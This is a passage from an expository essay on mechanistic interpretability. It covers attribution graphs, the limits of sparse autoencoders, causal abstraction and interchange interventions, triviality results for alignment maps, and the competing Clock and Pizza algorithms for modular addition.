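For example, if a latent for Texas has an activation of 4 and its connection to a latent that promotes "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, the Texas latent adds 2 to the Austin latent's input. The researchers drew these effects as a graph, removed the weak ones, and grouped latents with similar meanings by hand.

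The graph for the Dallas prompt had a path from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas. The Texas latents combined with latents for capitals to activate latents that promote the output "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the transcoder. To test it, the researchers intervened on the original model. They suppressed the latents for Texas and activated latents for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with Georgia gave "Atlanta", and replacing it with the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople", although substitutes that weren't American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

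Swapping the Texas latents for those of another state made the model produce that state's capital, which is very good evidence for the middle step. If the latents had only been correlated with Texas, the swap would not have had this effect. It also shows that later stages can use the same kind of signal for different places, so the model hasn't just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The match to the task analysis is still imperfect. Several latents represent "Texas", so the component for this content is a group of latents, which the researchers chose by looking at what each one represented. The network also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin that the analysis lacks, so the causal structures don't fully match. We could add this path to the analysis, but the analysis would then describe two methods working at once instead of a single chain of reasoning.

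The researchers also report that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they cover only part of what the model does. In a companion paper, Anthropic replaced parts of a smaller, 18-layer model with the largest transcoder it had trained for that model. The resulting model chose the same next word as the original about half the time. The graphs include error terms to correct for the difference, and these terms have effects but no interpretation. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

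The Dallas case supports a claim about one computation in one model. We can't treat it as typical, because three-quarters of the prompts have no satisfying account. The model may still have a separate part for each content in those prompts, since the tool may have missed the parts.

### Latents that split and latents that fail to fire

Matching each content to one part of a network requires a list of parts that doesn't depend too much on the method used to find them. Sparse autoencoders have several problems meeting this requirement.

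In feature splitting, a single latent in a small autoencoder is replaced by several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder had three such latents: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers choose the size of the autoencoder, so the number of parts depends partly on that choice.

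A worse problem is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. They studied latents that seemed to indicate a word's first letter. A latent for words starting with S would respond to most such words but not to a few, such as "short". Another latent, which responded mainly to "short", encoded that word's first letter instead.

This happens because training penalises the autoencoder by λ times the sum of its latents' values. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along the direction (1, 0) and the rest of its information about the word "short" along (0, 1). The word then produces the activity (1, 1). Two latents pointing along these directions would each need a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing diagonally between them would need a value of only about 1.41, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activity exactly,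 so training favours the single latent for its lower penalty, even though it is less faithful to how the model represents the word. The autoencoder therefore misses the direction for S, which the model still has.

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether the list is repeatable. They trained autoencoders on the same activity from the same model, changing only the random starting values. When autoencoders with about 131,000 latents were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. An older type of autoencoder, with a penalty like the one above, was more stable than a newer type that allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at once.

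The other 70% may still be meaningful, because two runs might divide the same information in different but equally intelligible ways, as the sum-and-difference network does with the two lights. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the latents as a useful way of dividing up activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

Patrick Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They called a list of units "canonical" if it is complete and its members can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they moved latents from large autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the approximation, so the smaller autoencoders had missed something. To test whether latents could be broken down, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had found. A latent for Einstein broke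 down into directions such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Williams and colleagues think these results are a problem only if there is one true way to divide a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one, and different divisions of a network might likewise help us control its output, understand how it generalises, or detect deception. This is a good answer to splitting, because a latent for base64 and a latent for digits in base64 can both be real, just as a population of cells and its members can.

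It is a weaker answer to absorption, because a latent labelled "starts with S" that doesn't activate on "short" is mislabelled at every level. The freedom to choose a division also doesn't help someone who wants to use that division as evidence. If one of several equally good lists is likely to contain a latent for each box in our task analysis, we learn less about the network from finding those latents than it seems. Vilas and colleagues add that neuroscientists rarely find a one-to-one mapping between neural parts and descriptions of what they do, even after years of trying to build up from the smallest parts.

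### Counting along a curve

These problems concern how to find the right directions, but some contents may have no direction at all. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). The model can continue a text whose lines are all about the same width, putting line breaks in suitable places. To do this, it has to work out how many characters are in the current line, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit.

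The researchers found that as the character count increases, the activity moves along a curve that twists through several dimensions, and each count corresponds to a position on that curve. If the count had a single direction instead, a count of 80 would be twice as far along it as a count of 40. A curve like this is a simple case of a manifold, a shape that looks flat or straight when we zoom in far enough.

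Transcoder latents divided this curve into stretches. Each latent responded most to a certain range of counts and less to counts on either side, much as a rat's place cell responds to locations. A single quantity therefore has many overlapping components if each latent is treated as a component, but only one if the whole curve is. In the second case, the component isn't a direction.

The curve helps the model compare quantities. A much simpler version would place each number on a circle, at an angle of 2 degrees per character. A count of 70 is at 140 degrees, and a line width of 80 is at 160 degrees. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product, which for points on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Here it is cos 20°, or about 0.94. If the model first rotates the count by 20 degrees, the two points coincide and the dot product reaches its maximum of 1. A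 part of the model that applies this rotation responds most strongly when ten characters remain on the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found parts of the model that rotate the curve for the count relative to the one for the line width. Several of these parts use different rotations, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any of them could alone. The researchers also changed where the model broke the line by changing its activity along the curve.

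They also produced something like a visual illusion. Certain pairs of characters, such as "@@", which has a special role in records of changes to computer code, disrupted the model's count and led it to misjudge the line's length. A characteristic mistake like this is good evidence of how the system works, as it was with the owls that turn towards phantom sounds.

This case supports a one-to-one match, because the character count, the line width and the remaining space each have an identifiable vehicle, and the causal relations between these vehicles make sense. But a researcher who searched only for directions would have found dozens of fragments and might have concluded that there was no such match.

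### The same picture from two networks

The way a network learns might determine whether its parts match separate contents. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the position of a point as input and outputs the point's brightness or colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked. The site then made slightly altered copies of the networks that had produced those pictures. After many rounds of selection, one network produced a picture of a skull. The researchers used conventional training to get another network to produce the same skull, starting from random weights and gradually reducing its errors.

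The networks' outputs were almost identical, but changing single weights had very different effects. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. The network also represented the symmetry of the face, so the two sides changed together where expected. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the skull at once.

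Kumar and colleagues call the internal organisation of the second network a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle the same thing, as with the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because things that should vary independently, such as the mouth and the eyes, share weights. The researchers suspect that large models have similar faults, which might make it harder for these models to generalise or learn new things.

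The experiment clearly shows that networks with the same output can have different parts. It is much weaker evidence about large models. Separating the mouth from the eyes is of little use in a network that learns a single picture, because the network never has to draw the skull with its mouth open. It is more useful in a model that learns from millions of pictures, in which mouths and eyes vary independently.

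The researchers also mostly changed individual weights. Changing several weights together in the conventional network might open the mouth without affecting anything else, just as changing two weights together removed one proposition about fur and kept the other. Someone who accepts directions as components would want to look for such combinations before concluding that the network lacks those parts.

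### Training the parts to separate

Researchers can train a network so that its parts are more likely to separate, instead of looking for separate parts after training. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on computer code and forced almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A typical unit then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a content over many units.

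OpenAI's method changes the network so that its own units are the components, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves the original network unchanged and is used to find a simpler description of its activity.

One task was to close quoted text in Python, which accepts single or double quotation marks but requires the closing mark to match the opening one. An analysis of this task has two contents, "there was a quotation mark here" and "it was double" (or "single"), which together determine the answer.

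The model had a separate component for each step in choosing a closing quotation mark. In an early layer, one unit activated on any quotation mark, and a second was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention component used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second signal to the end of the text, where the model used it to choose the closing mark.

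The researchers tested this by fixing the activity of everything outside the proposed mechanism at its average value. The remaining parts could still do the task, and removing the few connections between them made the model fail. The example meets all four conditions about as well as any other from a trained network, and its components are units rather than directions.

On a set of simple tasks, the sparse models needed on average about one-sixteenth as many parts as ordinary models that predicted text about equally well overall. More complicated tasks, such as tracking a variable's type, involved larger mechanisms that the researchers could explain only partly.

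Gao and colleagues estimated that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They could not yet make the sparse models much larger without losing the separation between parts. If training spreads contents over many units because this uses the units more efficiently, the extra computation is one consequence of giving each content its own units.

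A match in a sparse model also doesn't show that an ordinary model solves the task the same way. To connect the two, the researchers trained "bridges" that translate activity in a sparse model into activity in an ordinary one and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model's choice of closing mark shifted too. This suggests the ordinary model also represents the type of mark in a form that affects its answer, though the bridge may have picked out a combination of units that doesn't normally function as a part of that model.

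## Testing a mapping in a network, and the risk that it is trivial

Any method that searches a network for a match carries the same risk as OpenAI's bridge, because a flexible enough search might find one whatever the network does. How serious the risk is depends on how researchers test the match.

### Swapping a state between two runs

In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues explained the standard test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose our task analysis is that the network adds x and y first, and then adds z:

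S = x + y

answer = S + z

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that one component carries S, the sum of the first two. We run the network on (2, 3, 4), where S is 5 and the answer is 9. Then we run it on (6, 1, 9), where S is 7 and the answer is 16. Finally, we run the first input again, but give the component the state it had in the second run. If the component carries S, the network should now add 7 to 4 and answer 11.

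This swap is called an interchange intervention. It can also count against our analysis, because other hypotheses about the component predict other answers:

| What the component carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 11 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x alone | 13 |
| the whole sum | 16 |
| nothing the network uses | 9 |

One pair of inputs isn't enough. If the second input had been (6, 3, 9), a component for x + y and a component for x alone would both have led to the answer 13. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the analysis predicts. A given accuracy is weaker evidence when there are few possible answers, since guessing between two equally common answers gives about 50%.

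If the analysis makes the right prediction for every intervention in a specified set, it is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the high-level model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the model, and τ translates states of the network into values of the model's variables. We must get the same values whether we intervene on the network and translate the resulting state with τ, or run the model with the matching intervention.

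Constructive abstraction is a stricter version in which each variable has its own group of units and the groups don't overlap. This comes close to meeting the four conditions for a one-to-one match.

Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly. Geiger and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a network that took two pairs of objects as input and classified whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. They found no groups of units for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". But when they rotated the axes of the activity space, as one could do to turn the sum-and-difference network into the intensity network, they found a direction or set of directions for each content. Their method, distributed alignment search, starts with a candidate algorithm and adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes produce the outputs expected from the algorithm.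 The function that redescribes the activity is called an alignment map.

### The computing rock

Because the search adjusts the map to fit the algorithm, a good fit might reflect the map more than the network. Philosophers had a similar worry long before such searches existed.

Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through the physical states p₁, p₂ and p₃, and a program goes through the states A, B and A. If we let A stand for "p₁ or p₃" and B for "p₂", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam used reasoning of this kind to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every simple computation, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. If they were right, we would learn nothing about a brain from hearing that it performs a certain computation.

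Chalmers replied that this relabelling covers only what the rock happened to do. A program also determines what would have happened from a different state or with a different input, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Most computations also involve several values that can vary separately, so Chalmers requires a separate physical part for each value, with the right causal relations between the parts. A list of the rock's overall states doesn't provide such parts.

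Interchange interventions seem to test exactly what Chalmers asks for, because they change one part of a network and check what happens to the rest. Whether a network that passes escapes Putnam's argument depends on which alignment maps we allow.

### Fitting any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the triviality returns if the map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task, provided that

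- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are
- different inputs always leave different states in each layer
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer
- the network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network does the task correctly.

The adding network shows how the proof works. Suppose it adds y and z first, so that no part of it carries x + y. Each input produces a different state in a layer, and the map can rename each state as a pair of numbers, both of which encode the entire input. We designate the first number as the component for S. Swapping it produces a mixed pair, with one number from (6, 1, 9) and the other from (2, 3, 4).

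No ordinary input produces this mixed pair, so the map can translate it into any state that the layer doesn't normally use. Infinitely many of these unused states make the network answer 11, and whoever built the map added 7 and 4 in advance and chose one of them. The network then answers 11, as our analysis predicted, without having added 7 and 4 itself.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the networks behind language models almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same internal state.

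The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it, so the paper also reports attempts to train such maps. The first test used the task with two pairs of objects and a network with three layers of 16 units, which was right more than 99% of the time. When the maps were rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the contents are harder to separate there. More flexible maps were nearly perfect in every layer, which removed this evidence about where the contents are. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would have given about 50%.

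The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to complete sentences like "Ann and Bo found a key, and Bo gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, then answers with the other name. Only the two largest models learned to do this task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy.

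The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps of training, but a flexible map with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete.

The theorem doesn't cover these untrained networks, because they can't do the task and so violate its last assumption. The experiments add to the theorem by showing that a network can pass the test for an algorithm even when it can't do the task the algorithm solves.

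The search failed for one candidate algorithm for the first task, which stores a copy of the first object. Even flexible maps stayed at around 50% for it. With only 1,000 training examples, a map could reach over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it got no higher than 55%. The theorem implies that a map exists, but it may be too complicated for a given training method to find.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, such as rotations, we may miss contents that a network stores non-linearly, but if we allow any map, we learn nothing from the test. We also have no principled way to set a limit between these two extremes.

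### Linear maps and parasite features

A linear map can't assign an arbitrary state to every mixture, so allowing only linear maps rules out the construction used in the proof. This restriction may exclude little in large language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained language model stores a variable in a form that linear maps can't isolate. Such cases do occur in small networks. When Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained networks to repeat sequences of symbols, some networks represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the sequence by the vector's length.

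Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment about grammar. A competent model of English continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Suppose its choice depends on a direction n, whose value is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. Suppose we then add a unit g that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything.

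Let g be −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". A linear map can redescribe the two values as their sum and their difference:

"The man next to the counter": g = −2, n = −1, sum = −3, difference = −1

"The woman next to the counter": g = 2, n = −1, sum = 1, difference = 3.

If we move the sum from the second sentence into the first, the sum is 1 and the difference is still −1. Translating back gives

n = ½ × (1 − (−1)) = 1,

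which is the value for a plural subject, so the model says "The man next to the counter are". It looks as if the gender of the subject controls the number of the verb, although no such connection exists in the model. The map has joined a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

They also found parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in which the steering direction is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with using inactive directions in an intervention. This reply doesn't apply to the grammar example, where the steering direction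 is active in every sentence.

More careful tests could expose the spurious mapping in this example. Changing g alone does not affect the verb, so half of the supposed component plays no part in choosing it. Swapping between two different sentences about a woman also leaves "is" unchanged, whereas an algorithm that turns "woman" into a plural verb would produce "are". But these checks require us to suspect the right two directions, which nobody has labelled in a real model.

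### Simpler maps and new inputs

Another way to limit the map is to prefer simple maps. In the Pythia experiments, maps with only one or two layers eventually fitted the trained model perfectly but did not fit the untrained one, so the complexity needed for a good fit is informative. How much complexity is too much is harder to say. Researchers who decode contents from networks have similarly argued about how powerful a decoder should be, and Sutter and colleagues point out that they never settled the question. One proposed solution was to compare the decoder's success with its success on a task it could solve only by memorising. An untrained network provides a similar comparison for alignment maps.

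*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes that a good match between a network and an algorithm is already known, and examines which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve it. Researchers could use this to determine how far they can safely redescribe a network's activity, but they would still need another way to find the first match.

Geiger and colleagues think triviality is only partly a problem. The proof also shows how to control a network, since it specifies a change in the network for every change in the algorithm. If a good causal explanation lets us control what it explains, the fact that such a method always exists could even be a positive result. They are therefore inclined to accept a very permissive account of what it takes to implement an algorithm.

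They see the difficulty with this in two circuits that compare pairs of objects. The first circuit has a part for "the first pair matches" and a part for "the second pair matches", and it answers "yes" if the parts agree. The other circuit has a part for the first pair but no separate part for the second, and it works out the answer directly from all four objects. We can still define a second-pair part on paper, because the second pair matches exactly when the first-pair part agrees with the answer.

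To "set" this invented part to true, we have to rewire the second circuit so that its answer copies its first part. The second circuit then behaves as the first would if we set the first circuit's real part to true. On the permissive account, the second circuit therefore implements the first circuit's algorithm, though many people would deny that it does.

Geiger and colleagues answer that we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't seen. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the first algorithm, they should have little trouble when arrows replace the faces, because they only have to judge whether the arrows match and the remaining steps are the same. If the child's method were like the second circuit, we wouldn't have this reason to expect them to succeed.

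The experiments with names support this answer. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training data, the maps no longer fitted the untrained Pythia model. For the trained model, the flexible map still fitted perfectly and the rotation fitted fairly well. The untrained model had apparently passed only because the map had learned particular names.

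In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues provided evidence that real matches are useful in the way Geiger and colleagues want. In one task, a language model judges whether a price lies between two others, and the researchers changed the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Using only linear maps, they could predict from the state of the model's internal variables whether it would answer these unfamiliar versions correctly.

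Success on new inputs is a better requirement than simplicity, because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary cutoff. But it wouldn't rule out the parasite in the grammar example. The idle unit registers gender in every sentence, and n controls every verb, so the false match would also hold for new sentences. We would still have to show that the network itself connects what the component responds to with what the component does.

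### Several explanations of one small network

More than one explanation may pass the tests even if we ban complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

An even smaller network can have two competing interpretations. Its first unit counts how many of the two inputs are on, its second unit is 1 only when both are on, and its output is on if the first unit minus twice the second is positive.

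| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither on | 0 | 0 | off |
| one on | 1 | 0 | on |
| both on | 2 | 1 | off |

Two readings of the units fit every row of the table. We could take the first unit to represent "at least one is on" and the second to represent "both are on", with the output on when the first is true and the second is false. Or we could say that the first unit already represents "exactly one is on" whenever its value is 1, so that the output only repeats it.

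An interchange intervention distinguishes the two readings. With both inputs on, we replace the first unit's value with 1, its value when only one input is on. The second reading predicts that the output will come on, and the first predicts that it will stay off. The output stays off, because 1 − 2 × 1 is negative.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies that correspond to these steps. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and then interpret it. The team found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of a given circuit. In "what-then-where", researchers begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network with interchange interventions. This didn't give a unique answer either. The team tested only two algorithms for "exclusive or" in a network with two hidden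 layers of three units each, and each algorithm passed with 100% accuracy in more than one place.

Having several explanations of the same network is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one, and a detailed description doesn't conflict with a summary of it. But Méloux and colleagues counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same purpose and the same kind of simplification but differed in the algorithm or its location.

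They consider giving up the demand for a single explanation. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not mind having several that work. But we can't give up that demand for a content-isomorphic explanation, because it is a claim about which contents the network's parts carry. If two incompatible pairings pass every test, we need some other reason to prefer one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that a network has a unique explanation, which they call the "ur-explanation". It consists of the network's own computations over the representations it learned. Another explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activity layer by layer. This is a sensible standard, and it would rule out an explanation that gives the same outputs through different steps. But we can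 compare a step such as "the first pair matches" with a list of activations only if we have a way of translating one into the other, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

Méloux and colleagues used tiny networks that learned a single logical function. A network that uses the same parts for many tasks might allow fewer explanations, since an account of one part would have to fit all of its uses. But it would also offer far more places to look for a match, too many to list.

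### Clocks and pizzas

Different training runs can also lead to different methods for the same task. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because we subtract 12 whenever the sum is 12 or more.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to do this kind of addition with 113 "hours" instead of 12. The network placed the numbers around circles and added their angles. The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks used a different method. They named the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

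Let θₐ and θ_b be the angles of the two numbers. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the angle of their sum, using rules such as

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

The Pizza instead finds the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. The midpoint of each pair lies towards 2. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three midpoints are on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

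This method doesn't work when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't pick out any line. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

We can tell the methods apart by how strongly a network favours each possible answer c. On a single circle the scores are roughly

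Clock: cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

Pizza: |cos(½(θₐ − θ_b))| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c).

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the Pizza's score also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 1 and 3, which are 60 degrees apart, the right answer's score is cos 30°, or about 0.87. For 12 and 4, the score is cos 60°, or 0.5. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned. Some networks used several copies of the methods at once. A task analysis that correctly describes one network may therefore not describe another, even if both have the same training data and give the same answers.

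In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, though only approximately, each group of units in the network narrows the possible answers to a smaller set, and the right answer is the one that is in every set.

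If they are right, a coarse analysis with one content for each group's clue fits both kinds of network, but a finer analysis, with a content for the midpoint or for the sum of the angles, fits only one. Clock and Pizza still differ at the finer level, where they lead to different predictions about the scores.

A large model may use neither method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. A model that has already learned to add ordinary numbers can reuse that ability for a cyclic task, even though a circular representation might seem more natural.

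### What the evidence entitles us to conclude

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their methods support. They sort questions about a network using Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The lowest rung concerns whether two things vary together, the next whether changing one changes the other, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself answer questions on a higher one.

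Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict from a layer's activity whether the model will refuse, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents or computes it. If they can cause refusals by changing the activity, this shows that the change has that effect under the conditions they tested. It doesn't show that they have found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work on new attempts to get round the model's safeguards. At the top of the ladder, they might ask which change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted. The answer would apply to that run, but not necessarily to others.

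Joshi and colleagues also recommend stating which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. They compare these to two pieces of iron, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In the adding network, researchers can distinguish a component for x + y from one for x only by making swaps that change y. Anyone who claims a one-to-one match should therefore list the interventions behind the claim and the rival matches those interventions exclude.

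This advice is useful even though nobody can list every rival. Following it would turn "this component carries the sum" into a more modest claim about a specific set of inputs and class of maps, which other researchers could try to refute.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain area stops the birds from singing properly, but they recover after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden change apparently disrupts other areas that depend on this one, so the effect on song doesn't reveal what the silenced area contributes. In language models, removing an attention component can make it look less important than it is, because later parts of the model sometimes make up for the loss, to an extent that varies with the input.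 Interchange interventions reduce these problems because researchers give a component a state that it has in normal use and predict a specific new answer.

Researchers also test how components depend on each other, since two parts with the right contents can be organised in several ways. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, cells in a frontal area on both sides of its brain signal which movement it will be. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Each side can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. A task analysis with one box for the plan would leave this out, and silencing only one side could suggest that the area wasn't needed.

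Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of component as a hypothesis and checking which level of description stays the same when other things change. As a network trains, the parts that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm remains much the same. Sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points often learn different individual latents, but a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the wider subspaces containing them are reproducible. If so, a subspace may be a better candidate for a component than any latent inside it, even when the latent has a more appealing label.
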